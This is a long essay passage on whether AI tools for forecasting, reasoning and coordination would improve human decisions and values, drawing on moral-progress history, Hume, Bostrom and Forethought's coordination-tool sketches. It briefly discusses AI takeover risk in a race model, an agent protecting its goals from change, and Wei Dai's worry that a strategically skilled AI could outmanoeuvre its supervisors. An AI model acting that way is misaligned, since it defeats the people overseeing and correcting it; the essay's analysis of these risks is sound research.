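Other people know the most important fact, that animals can suffer, and eat meat anyway. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, a think tank, 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans, and over 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice. The institute's research director says in *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming despite eating turkeys* (2017) that fewer than a tenth of Americans are vegetarian. Some may think that the animals they eat lived well,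 since most Americans underestimate how much of their food comes from factory farms, but few can be eating meat because they think animals don't suffer.

Not all of these people are indifferent. Bailey Norwood ran auctions in which 300 consumers from three US cities spent their own money on eggs and pork that differed only in how well the animals had lived. Faunalytics' *Presentation For The American Dairy Science Association* reports that most would pay extra for cage-free eggs. A shopper may also reasonably think that her own purchases hardly affect what farmers do, and keep buying cheap eggs while supporting a law that binds everyone. In the Sentience Institute's poll, 49% supported a ban on factory farming. For such people, buying cheap eggs is partly a coordination problem, which a law could solve the way a treaty solves an arms race.

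Their support may be weak, however. The same poll found 47% in favour of banning slaughterhouses, but when Rethink Priorities, in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, gave people arguments for and against such a ban and asked them to explain their answers, only about 8% were in favour. A larger survey with the same approach found 16%. Banning slaughterhouses is more drastic than banning factory farms, so support for a factory farm ban might fall less. Still, Social Change Lab found that only 1% of respondents named factory farming among the top three issues facing their country, even though 56% in Britain and 45% in the United States supported a ban.

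On this evidence, the public is partly mistaken and partly unconcerned. Better information would probably improve the lives of some animals, because many people care about them to some extent. It would help much less where people already know the animals suffer but think cheap meat matters more.

### How much of the danger is error?

Finnveden's argument is strongest for extinction, since almost nobody gains from it. But people can accept a large risk of an outcome they don't want. For example, a leader might value winning a race to powerful AI at 100, a rival's victory at 50 and an AI takeover at 0. If she holds back, the rival wins without a takeover. If she races, she has an even chance of beating the rival, provided no takeover occurs. Racing is then worth it to her if the risk of takeover is below a third. If she valued the rival's victory at 95, she would race only if the risk was below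 about 2.6%.

The leader's beliefs about takeover can be perfectly calibrated in both cases. Finnveden recognises this problem and names such races as another significant reason for his worry. He expects a government that saw a significant risk of takeover to stop its own companies from racing. He is less sure about races between countries, but fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more. That might be right, because better information could also show the leader that her rival's victory would be less terrible than she thinks. But better information wouldn't help if she understood her rival perfectly and still couldn't bear to lose.

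A person who risks human extinction also risks his own life, but he may still ignore the harm to others. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later. An ambitious person might accept a 1% risk of death for the chance to rule the world. If he cares only about himself, he makes no mistake by imposing the same risk on everyone else.

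Good advice also has to reach the people in charge and change what they do. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. Finnveden says that political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today and won't disappear on their own. He thinks most people respond to evidence somewhat but follow it poorly, and believe what suits them when the evidence is unclear enough to let them justify it. He therefore hopes to persuade people to invest in new forecasting methods before anyone knows whose side the forecasts will favour. A company might agree to this in advance and still look for flaws in the method when the forecasts count against a profitable product.

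A few people do want a catastrophe, but Finnveden strongly suspects that everyone else could stop them if they understood the danger. If each of the eighty or so would-be mass killers imagined earlier makes one serious attempt to kill everyone, and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, there is still about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. If the authorities have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, that risk falls to about 8%. Better detection would help a great deal, but it might have to be almost perfect unless the weapons are so hard to make that most of the eighty never get to try.

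The argument is much weaker for oppression, exploitation and neglect, because some people gain from them. A dictator who knows exactly how many prisoners die in his labour camps may keep the camps open because they make money. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders take the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he considers them very important in practice. A leader may start such a war with excellent forecasts and never regret it. Preventing it requires giving the people who would suffer enough power to refuse, or getting the leader to care what happens to them.

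## The argument that better understanding improves values

A leader who would profit from a war might refuse to start it if he cared about the people it would kill. Some writers think that better understanding would lead people to care more about others. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Ozzie Gooen (2025) expects that "epistemics change values more than values change epistemics", though he gives no evidence. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that AI could help people imagine what would happen if they followed a moral principle, and could teach them why people disagree about morality so that they could decide which of their intuitions to trust.

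Understanding could change aims by correcting false beliefs, exposing inconsistency, making other people's suffering vivid or, if there are moral truths, revealing them. For example, militia members who believe that a neighbouring people plan to wipe them out might learn that no such plan exists. They might notice that they condemn the killing of civilians only when the civilians are their own, or hear a survivor describe their last raid and no longer want to carry out another. Or they might come to see that the raids are wrong, much as a mathematician comes to see that a theorem is true.

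### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never gives anyone an aim. A militiaman can learn by reasoning that his neighbours are unarmed, but whether he then relaxes or attacks depends on what he already wants. But Hume allowed that a passion gives way once we see that it rests on a falsehood. So a militiaman who wanted only safety will go home when he learns that his neighbours are harmless, though his ultimate aim has not changed.

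A follower of Hume can also accept that a survivor's story changes people by appealing to their sympathy, and that contradictions trouble people who hate to be hypocrites. It is harder for them to accept that people change by discovering moral truths. On Hume's view, a militiaman who discovered that raiding was wrong would still need some desire to avoid doing wrong.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes a related claim about all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant artificial mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions.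 A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves. An intelligent agent might still have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might never form any. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking all his operations for Tuesdays.

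Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and we can't infer from it how common they are. An adult of almost any height could have almost any weight, yet tall people are usually heavier. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. Most people feel some sympathy and some shame, and better understanding could act on both. It might therefore improve values in nearly every human society even if the thesis is true. Since this effect would depend on motives that most humans share, finding it among humans wouldn't tell us much about minds with very different motives.

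Another of Bostrom's arguments, which applies more directly to people, is that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A secret police chief who suspects that meeting prisoners' families would soften him can avoid them, and better foresight would help him do so. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some agents may also want new values, such as compassion, and better foresight would help a chief who hoped to become kinder as well as one determined to stay ruthless.

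### Can we separate thinking well from being good?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that Persson and Savulescu treat better cognition as little more than extra knowledge. Carter and Gordon describe two people who know a lot but, in their view, each lack a kind of wisdom. Derek memorises sports statistics until he has ruined his relationships and can't make everyday decisions, and he doesn't know how to live well. Matilda knows plenty of science and follows a columnist's sound advice on how to live, but she never asks why any of it is right and has no deep understanding of what matters. Most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wicked person can't have it. If they are right, making people wiser also makes them morally better.

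Carter and Gordon also argue in the other direction, that moral improvement has to include better judgement if it means feeling gratitude and anger when they are appropriate. Gratitude involves judging that someone has done you a favour, and on Martha Nussbaum's theory, anger is itself the judgement that someone has wronged you.

Carter and Gordon's conclusion is about what people should aim at when they try to improve thinking. They don't believe that knowing what is right is enough to make someone do it, and they call it obviously implausible that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. If wisdom is part of cognition and wicked people can't be wise, then the best cognition includes good values by definition. But a forecasting service can give the secret police accurate probabilities without making them wise. Carter and Gordon would judge each enhancement by its likely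 effects, such as whether it would lead people to treat one another better or increase the risk from destructive technology. By that test, a coach that helps users examine their lives might pass while the forecasting service fails.

### Correcting false beliefs

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think that false beliefs do a lot to sustain cruelty. On their theory, people become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with signs of threat, such as disease or scarcity, much as water fleas grow armour when predators are near. What a culture teaches about outsiders can have the same effect, even if it is false. Propagandists exploit this by portraying a group as dangerous or less than human. Correcting such beliefs should therefore widen people's concern for others, but reducing disease or scarcity should do so too.

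One test of the argument is how the American Psychiatric Association came to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published the results of personality tests she had given to 30 gay and 30 straight men. Expert judges couldn't tell from the results which men were gay, and they rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. The association didn't drop the diagnosis until 1973, after gay activists had spent several years disrupting its meetings and arguing with its members. Hooker's findings gave the activists a strong case, but it probably took organised pressure to make the association act.

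Public opinion took even longer to change. In the General Social Survey, a regular poll of Americans, about three-quarters of respondents around 1990 said that sex between adults of the same sex was always wrong, roughly as many as in 1973. Opinion softened later, as more people learned that a friend or a brother was gay. They were learning facts too, but about someone they already loved, so it is hard to say how much the facts alone changed their minds.

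Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, use the decline of homophobia to ask what share of the change in attitudes moral reasoning must explain to count as an important cause of progress. A tenth might be enough, but half a percent might not. They argue that the evidence doesn't even establish that reasoning causes moral progress.

### Exposing inconsistency

Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American group notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, by Kumar and May, recounts how people she had befriended on Twitter asked her thoughtful questions that exposed inconsistencies in her beliefs, and how she left the church in 2012. She says their friendliness made her willing to listen, but without their arguments she might never have changed her mind.

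Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think something similar happens to whole societies. In their theory, as Rehren and Blunden describe it, people first get a more accurate picture of what others are like and how society treats them. They then notice that they judge similar cases differently, and they give up the judgement that is harder to defend. But an argument's conclusion can also spread when only a few people work through the argument and the rest copy someone they admire or obey a new law. Rehren and Blunden call reasoning an indirect cause in that case. Much of the difficulty with historical examples is telling the two processes apart.

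The American Revolution exposed an inconsistency in every rebel colony, where men who demanded liberty for themselves were holding slaves. In 1780 Pennsylvania's legislators passed a law to end slavery gradually, citing their own escape from British tyranny in the preamble. South Carolina's leaders also knew the argument, but slavery continued in their state until the end of the Civil War. Abolition would have cost them far more. In the 1790 census, enslaved people made up 43% of South Carolina's population and less than 1% of Pennsylvania's. Pennsylvania also had many Quakers, who had been organising against slavery for years. Even in Pennsylvania, the law freed only children born after it passed, and owners could make them work until they were 28.

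The argument seems to have mattered in Pennsylvania, because the small number of slaves made abolition feasible but didn't give anyone a reason to want it. In South Carolina, where the planters' wealth depended on slavery, exposing the inconsistency achieved very little. People can also become consistent by giving up the better of two beliefs. A planter who noticed the conflict between equality and slavery could decide that he had never believed in equality.

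### Making suffering vivid

John Newton captained slave ships, and few people saw the slave trade more closely. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade then. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton left the sea in 1754 but didn't publish his attack on the trade until 1788, so for decades, having seen the suffering himself wasn't enough to make him oppose it publicly.

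Most Britons had never seen a slave ship, so campaigners printed a plan of the *Brookes* with more than 400 people lying in rows below deck. It became one of the movement's best-known images. Supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions in 1792 alone, but as the Sentience Institute notes in its history of the campaign, Parliament didn't abolish the slave trade until 1807 or slavery itself until 1833. The picture reached so many people because the movement's Abolition Committee, which dates from 1787, paid printers and had supporters in many towns, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of the image from that of the organisation.

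Changed interests may also have contributed to abolition. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that the West Indian colonies had become less valuable to Britain, which made abolition easier. Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain through the revolution in Haiti that began in 1791 and the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32. When Parliament finally freed them, it paid them nothing and paid their owners £20 million. MPs evidently used the money to overcome the opposition of owners they had not persuaded that slavery was wrong.

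I think moral argument gave the abolition movement its aim, organisation turned that aim into political pressure, and revolt and compensation helped determine when the movement succeeded. Freed people then influenced what abolition meant. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that their disputes with employers and governments over the terms of free labour were critical to how society understood freedom. Former slaves in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States could point out failings in the new arrangements that their former owners had strong reasons to overlook.

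Seeing suffering vividly can also make people crueller. Buchanan and Powell warn that empathy tends to favour people close to us, so strengthening it in general can increase hostility to outsiders. If the militia's leaders show members photographs of their own murdered children, the members will probably fight harder. To avoid this, an AI system that makes consequences vivid would also need to show the neighbours' dead, but the militia's leaders would be unlikely to buy such a system.

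### Discovering moral truths

*The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) points out that the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. We might expect this if slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and people can find that out. But people looking for the same truth often find it independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but that no lasting, successful moral campaign against it arose before the British one. He attributes this partly to the enormous economic incentives to keep slavery.

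If twenty slaveholding societies had each had an independent 50% chance of producing such a campaign, the chance that at most one would do so would be about one in 50,000. If each had only a 5% chance, it would be about 74%. The historical record therefore suggests that lasting campaigns were unlikely in most societies. This doesn't mean that the wrongness of slavery was hard to discover. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, but he had no printing press and no parliament to petition. Britain also used its navy and influence to suppress the slave trade elsewhere, so we can't know how many other societies would have turned against it on their own.

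Sceptics doubt that the change was a discovery. A reviewer of Buchanan and Powell in The New York Review of Books objects that theories of moral progress always defend the values of the theorist's own time and place. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this problem by judging how a change came about. A new norm is more likely to be an improvement if people reached it by reducing their biases or by trying out new ways of living. For example, slaveholders could easily believe that slaves were content while nobody let the slaves testify. If that belief collapsed once former slaves could speak freely, we have a reason to prefer the later view without assuming that it is correct. This is good evidence that people learned something, but it doesn't show that they discovered a moral truth independent of human opinion.

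Buchanan and Powell give people's ability to examine and revise the rules they live by a central role in moral progress. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, find this account too intellectual. They think British abolition was less sudden than it looks because it depended on norms, technologies and institutions that had developed over a very long time. If they are right, giving everyone an excellent research assistant might do little to improve values in a country that lacked those institutions.

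### When better reasoning produces better excuses

Slavery's defenders improved their arguments as abolitionists did. Many earlier American slaveholders had called slavery a necessary evil, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina defended it as "a positive good". In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. Both men were educated and ingenious, but they started from a conclusion that protected their society's wealth and used their abilities to defend it.

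Kumar and May accept that reasoning from principles can produce rationalisations, because broad principles can be interpreted in so many ways. They think discussion can correct this. A liberal and a conservative may each be rationalising, but if both are open to good arguments and quick to spot bad ones, they can end up with the best reasons either has offered. This requires each side to hear the other. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions, and no enslaved person could answer Calhoun in the Senate.

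AI tools might make it easier to avoid opposing arguments. In a piece of speculative fiction, Gooen imagines political camps and companies using AI systems with their own biases built in. A more accurate system exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and rival systems teach their users to distrust it. The systems all come to agree on precise facts about the near future, because users can check them. The less accurate ones keep their users by developing world views that are very hard to test. The incentive to build such systems is plausible. A secret police force, for example, would want both an accurate turnout forecast for a demonstration and a convincing case that the demonstrators are traitors, and it could buy both from the same company.

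### What each side predicts

People who learn something may then behave better even if their aims have not changed, so such cases alone do not establish the hopeful view. The table lists results that would help distinguish that view from two alternatives.

| Observation | If understanding improves values | If aims stay the same | If reasoning mainly produces excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that a group they mistreat is as capable as they are | Many treat it better, even at a cost to themselves | Only those who already cared, or who stand to gain, treat it better | Many accept the fact and find another justification |
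| People with opposing interests become better informed | Their moral views move closer together | They agree more about facts but still want different things | Their moral views move further apart |
| Skilled reasoners can cheat without anyone finding out | They cheat less than others | They cheat about as often, but more effectively | They cheat at least as often and feel better about it |

Each of the three views could be right about different people or subjects. Slaveholders may have made excuses while shoppers in Bristol changed their minds, because the shoppers had much less to lose. Researchers should therefore vary how much people would lose by changing their minds. If understanding changes aims, some of the improvement should survive when kindness requires a large sacrifice. If the improvement disappears as soon as people have to give something up, they probably cared only a little,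 or cared mostly about seeming kind.

Buchanan and Powell's theory implies a further test. If security widens people's concern, then people who become safer from violence and disease should treat outsiders better even if they reason no better than before, and people who reason better but feel more threatened should treat outsiders worse. Comparing educated people in rich, peaceful countries with uneducated people in poor, violent ones can't show which difference matters.

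## The argument for choosing which tools to build and who gets them

Even if better understanding rarely changes what people want, someone still has to decide which tools to build, in what order, and for whom. A company with a forecasting service can refuse to serve the secret police. A foundation can fund outbreak detection years before anyone writes software that designs pathogens. People who favour choosing tools and users in this way doubt that better collective reasoning is good or bad in general, because the effect depends on the tool, who uses it, and what else exists when it arrives. So they would not try to speed up every kind of reasoning at once.

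### The order in which technologies arrive

This approach grew out of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces that idea to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over timing, and that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

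Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined to get around it. He finds it plausible that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

A made-up example shows why the order in which tools arrive matters. Suppose a tool for designing pathogens takes ten years of research, while a system that could vaccinate everyone within weeks takes eight years of research and another six to build factories and train staff. People could then use the pathogen tool to attack for four years before the vaccination system was ready. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% in each of those years, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

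If every researcher had an AI assistant that doubled the speed of research, the pathogen tool would arrive in year 5 and the vaccine system in year 10, because the factories would take as long as before. The gap would grow to five years and the risk to about 23%. If only the vaccine researchers had the assistant, their system would be ready in year 10, the same year as the pathogen tool.

Speeding everything up isn't always worse. If the factories were also built twice as fast, the gap would shrink to two years. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002, that an early superintelligence would shorten the time between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

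Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen finds that thoughtful, well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. A seemingly defensive missile shield can let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation, and even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it when the victims don't. Technologies already in use are often easier to classify, and hardly anyone objects to flame-retardant building materials. But funders have to choose years before a technology is in use. Nielsen recommends that independent reviewers with different outlooks keep reassessing each line of work, and that researchers study which past technologies turned out unexpectedly well or badly.

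### From technology to ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea to knowledge in general and called it "differential intellectual progress". They proposed prioritizing intellectual work that reduces risk over work that increases it, so that research on making AI safe would outpace research on making it more capable. Brian Tomasik takes up their proposal in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), although he would rather reduce suffering than risk. He thinks advancing social science and philosophy is mostly good, while developing faster computer hardware and artificial consciousness is probably bad.

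Tomasik lists education, cognitive enhancement and economic growth among the areas where he can't tell whether faster progress would help. Education, for example, speeds up technology as well as wisdom. He is more confident about interdisciplinary education that includes philosophy, and says this would make him slightly more inclined to advise a cousin to study physics and philosophy rather than electrical engineering.

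Tomasik is also unsure about tools for collective reasoning. Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts" as ways to help major institutions respond sensibly to AI. Tomasik discussed these under a heading that ends in two question marks. He warned that such tools would indirectly speed up technology and might accelerate arms races if militaries used them.

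Tomasik bases his case against general acceleration partly on a thought experiment. If medieval Europeans had developed technology fast enough to nearly build general AI, their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too. But they would have lacked the centuries of moral and political learning that came later, and would probably have made worse decisions about AI. The example assumes that societies need time as well as wealth to become wiser. Tomasik admits that waiting has its own dangers, such as another cold war, and that growth may make societies more tolerant.

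He nevertheless expects greater wisdom to help people with many different values, because it lets them find compromises. Disaster shelters are an exception. Tomasik opposes shelters that would preserve civilisation, because he fears that the survivors' descendants would spread suffering through space. Suppose that ten people work for shelters and one works against them, and that education raises these numbers to 1,000 and 100. The ratio is still ten to one, but the net effort behind shelters has risen from 9 to 900, so Tomasik's side is further from its goal even though it has a hundred times as many people.

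### Understanding and building

Finnveden, in his essay for Forethought, suggests dividing AI's abilities into understanding, which means forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and building, which includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for AI to become better at understanding relative to building, because new technologies could cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could help prevent both.

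Choosing which tools to build is useful only if people can improve either technical skill or political judgement without improving the other equally. Finnveden gives four reasons to think they can. People who build technology usually get better feedback, since a programmer can run the code while a diplomat may wait a decade to learn whether a treaty worked. They can also more often make useful, precise mathematical models. Technology tends to divide into specialised parts, so a battery chemist can ignore elections, whereas someone forecasting a war may have to consider harvests, army morale and a president's health together. Political bias also distorts judgements about wars more than those about batteries.

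Finnveden grants that all four differences have exceptions. Meteorologists are trying to understand the weather, yet they have precise equations and learn within a day whether a forecast was right. A company that develops a drug for dementia may wait years for a trial result. His argument only requires the differences to hold often enough that some methods help understanding more than they help other work. He would study which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, partly by having AI systems try to mislead them as subtly as possible. This research would help programmers less, because they can check their code by running it.

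Developers may neglect understanding unless someone makes a deliberate effort to improve it. Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. He sees a similar problem with persuasion, where it is easier to measure whether an AI system has changed someone's mind than whether it has convinced them of something true.

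His distinction is more useful for preventing accidents than for preventing oppression. A forecast of how many people will join a demonstration is pure understanding, yet a government can use it to arrest the organisers. Understanding can also help builders, for example when a weapons laboratory uses a forecast to choose the line of research most likely to succeed.

#### Strategy and philosophy

Different kinds of understanding carry different risks. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued about AI strategy since 2004, compares philosophical competence, or skill at questions such as what is worth wanting, with strategic competence, or skill at steering through complicated, high-stakes events. People who are bad at philosophy but good at strategy can at least suspect that they are missing something and slow down. People with the opposite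 strengths may avoid philosophical mistakes but still make strategic ones.

Wei Dai thinks that making AI systems better at strategy may be extremely important, because such systems could help people plan and might avoid disastrous mistakes of their own. But he calls strategic competence "even more of a double-edged blade" than philosophical competence. One likely reason is that a system that plans well could outmanoeuvre its supervisors, or help someone else do so. He considers improving human strategic thinking more robustly good, but he sees no obvious way to do it, and he leans towards slowing AI down to gain time.

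A reader replied that developers could reduce this tension by deliberately building AI tools that make groups of people better at strategy. The scenario planner in Forethought's sketches is one example. It could show a health minister several possible futures and leave the decision to her, whereas an autonomous AI agent might carry out a plan itself. This approach addresses the danger from AI systems with plans of their own, but not the danger from the militia, which is also a group of people and would use a scenario planner.

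Another commenter questioned Wei Dai's preferred plan, which was to create more human geniuses through cloning or embryo selection before anyone builds advanced AI. The commenter pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety, so more of them would probably speed up both dangerous and protective research and lead to the same outcome sooner. The same objection applies to any tool that makes all researchers smarter.

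### Coordination tools that are harder to abuse

Coordination tools are especially hard to sort by purpose because a peace conference and a cartel need much the same help. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) expresses caution about speeding up the whole field and calls for projects to select versions that favour protection over harm. It describes six tools, roughly in order of current feasibility.

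| Tool | What it would do | A problem the writers identify |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people and propose decisions they can live with | Participants may lie or try to manipulate the system |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator | A party can sometimes gain by misleading the mediator |
| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes cheaply, with human review for a larger fee | AI judges can't yet offer the fairness and neutrality required |
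| Background networking | Introduce people whose wishes and skills match | Open data invites surveillance, and secret data lets criminals find partners |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's internal records with its public claims | False alarms could damage an honest department |
| Confidential monitoring | Inspect one party's secret records on behalf of another | The parties may be a cartel or a group of plotters |

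Structured transparency is meant for cases like the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongfully prosecuted in connection with the Horizon computer system. An AI system with access to internal records might have detected that they didn't match the organisation's public statements. The sketches also describe "charter tech", which would search constitutions, treaties and company rules for loopholes and suggest fixes.

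Forethought names three ways coordination tools could do serious harm. AI companies could collude against the rest of society, and a small group could plot a coup. People could also become more selfish, because automated systems would replace social ways of securing cooperation that also encourage decency. A builder who depends on his neighbours' good opinion has a reason to be honest and a reason to help when someone's roof leaks. If an AI arbitrator enforces all his contracts, he may still have a reason to be honest but no longer have that reason to help.

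A society can also be well coordinated but badly run. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* notes in a footnote that the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself is to put a dictator or a misaligned AI in control. It says the hard part is keeping the society "anchored to the good".

Forethought gives three reasons for going ahead anyway. First, the benefits could be very large. AI developers who can't coordinate may have to race even if they would all rather be careful, and better coordination would also help the rest of society resist plotters. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a mathematical model that gives this argument some support. When firms trust one another little, every equilibrium (an outcome in which no firm gains by changing course alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they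 may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Clark concludes that firms will need ways to share information about their AI development and verify what others tell them.

This is a good argument for verification, but the benefit is close to the first of the three harms. The same auditor could enforce an agreement among AI companies to slow down or one to keep their prices high.

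Forethought's second reason is that these tools are useful enough that someone will almost certainly build them, so careful people should get involved early. That is a better argument for influencing the design than for hurrying, since a public sketch may attract careless builders too. The third reason is that some applications, such as transparent facilitation and charter tech that everyone can use, seem to offer little scope for misuse. Forethought still calls the overall balance an open question. It isn't confident about which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

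#### Two tools compared

Suppose five cement companies agree to keep prices high. Each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. A confidential auditor could read every company's invoices and report only whether each had charged the agreed price. This would hold the cartel together, just as inspections did for the missile treaty.

The auditor would help the cartel stay secret by deleting the invoices afterwards, leaving less for a prosecutor to find, and by replacing people who might talk. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, a scheme that needs 40 managers and accountants stays secret about 45% of the time, but one that needs only five executives and an auditor stays secret about 90% of the time.

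Transparent facilitation is much less useful to the cement companies, because if the facilitator publishes its summaries and proposals, they can't use it to fix prices without their customers finding out. Transparent facilitation also works best with many honest participants. A town planning a flood wall can learn from every resident who knows where the water collects, but a cartel has to stay small to keep its secret.

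This protection depends on the facilitator staying open. The cement companies could run a private copy of the same software, unless its operator banned private sessions. Openness also does little to stop people who feel no need to hide. A militia that published its deliberations could no longer surprise its targets, but a national majority could openly agree to take the vote away from a minority, and an excellent facilitator might help it plan how.

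Wide access makes some tools safer. If only the ruling party can search the constitution for loopholes, it may use them to stay in power. If the opposition and the newspapers can search too, they have a chance to get the loopholes closed first. The effect is less clear for confidential monitoring, because wide access would let small firms and poor countries make agreements they can't check today, but it would also let gangs do so.

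A record of how people use the auditor could make it safer without making it useless. The auditor might tell a competition authority who had hired it and what they had asked, while keeping the underlying data secret. An official who saw that five cement companies wanted to check one another's prices would know whom to investigate. But two rival states have no competition authority above them, and international agreements are among the uses Forethought most wants confidential checks for. Neither state would open its weapons programme to the public. In such cases secrecy makes abuse easier but also makes an agreement possible, so developers can't simply limit themselves to transparent tools.

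### Choosing the users

Another approach is to help only institutions whose aims are already good, a form of value-oriented improvement. The Effective Institutions Project, which works on the decisions of powerful organisations, has a framework for choosing which institutions to help and how. The project warns against improvements that benefit an institution but harm the world, so an institution must meet at least a minimal standard before anyone improves its methods. If people are deeply cynical about an organisation's official mission, the project recommends judging the organisation by the aims its behaviour reveals.

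Someone using the framework estimates how much good a reform would do, how long it would last, and how much their own involvement would add. They also estimate the chance of making things worse, for example because a failed attempt crowds out a better one in the next five years. The project stresses that these estimates are extremely uncertain and treats the results as suggestions. Its case studies of the City of Zürich and the US Food and Drug Administration are meant to show how the method works.

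#### Who decides which aims are good?

The Effective Institutions Project's framework partly leaves the definition of a better world to its users. One definition measures years of life adjusted for wellbeing, and another measures reductions in existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently losing most of the future's potential. The framework can show where these definitions disagree, but it can't settle which one to use. For example, a reform that shortens waiting times at clinics could score well on the first and close to zero on the second.

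Choosing who gets a tool is even harder when the people choosing are also competitors. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a development which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, but is an advantage if it comes from countries "we identify as responsible". Most governments consider themselves responsible, so if two rivals both follow this rule, both will speed up development and each will see the other's progress as a threat.

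Refusing the worst customers is easier to defend than ranking all the others. People who campaign to protect embryos and people who campaign to protect insects would probably agree that nobody should help a secret police force arrest peaceful demonstrators. A company could refuse to sell its tools to that force without deciding which campaign deserves its support.

Finnveden would mostly spread epistemic tools widely instead of looking for deserving users. He thinks it would probably be great if many people quickly got access to strong tools. If the tools are powerful enough, he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Wide release is much better suited to fact-checking and forecasting tools than to software that designs pathogens, where one malicious user could be enough to cause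 a disaster.

#### Do the tools stay with the chosen users?

Nielsen gives the example of the advanced machines that print computer chips, a technology that has been slow to spread. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on them, and under pressure from the United States it has restricted its sales to China. Nielsen doesn't doubt that others could copy ASML's technology, but thinks it might take them well over a decade. Forecasting software has no such bottleneck, because anyone with the files can copy it for almost nothing.

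Tomasik thought it might be slightly worse if China overtook the United States, because he saw the Chinese government as more authoritarian and less concerned with animals. But he expected the speed of global progress to matter much more, since most civilian technology crosses borders.

A head start may be worth little unless people use it to achieve something lasting. In the earlier example where harmful actors held 20% of the power, a one-unit rise in everyone's decision quality added 0.16 of good and 0.20 of harm. Suppose these are yearly amounts and the benign actors get the tool three years early. Society gains 0.48 in those three years, then loses 0.04 a year once the harmful actors catch up, so the gain is gone after another twelve years. But if the health agency uses its three years to build vaccine factories, the factories will still be there after that.

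#### Will general AI models replace special tools?

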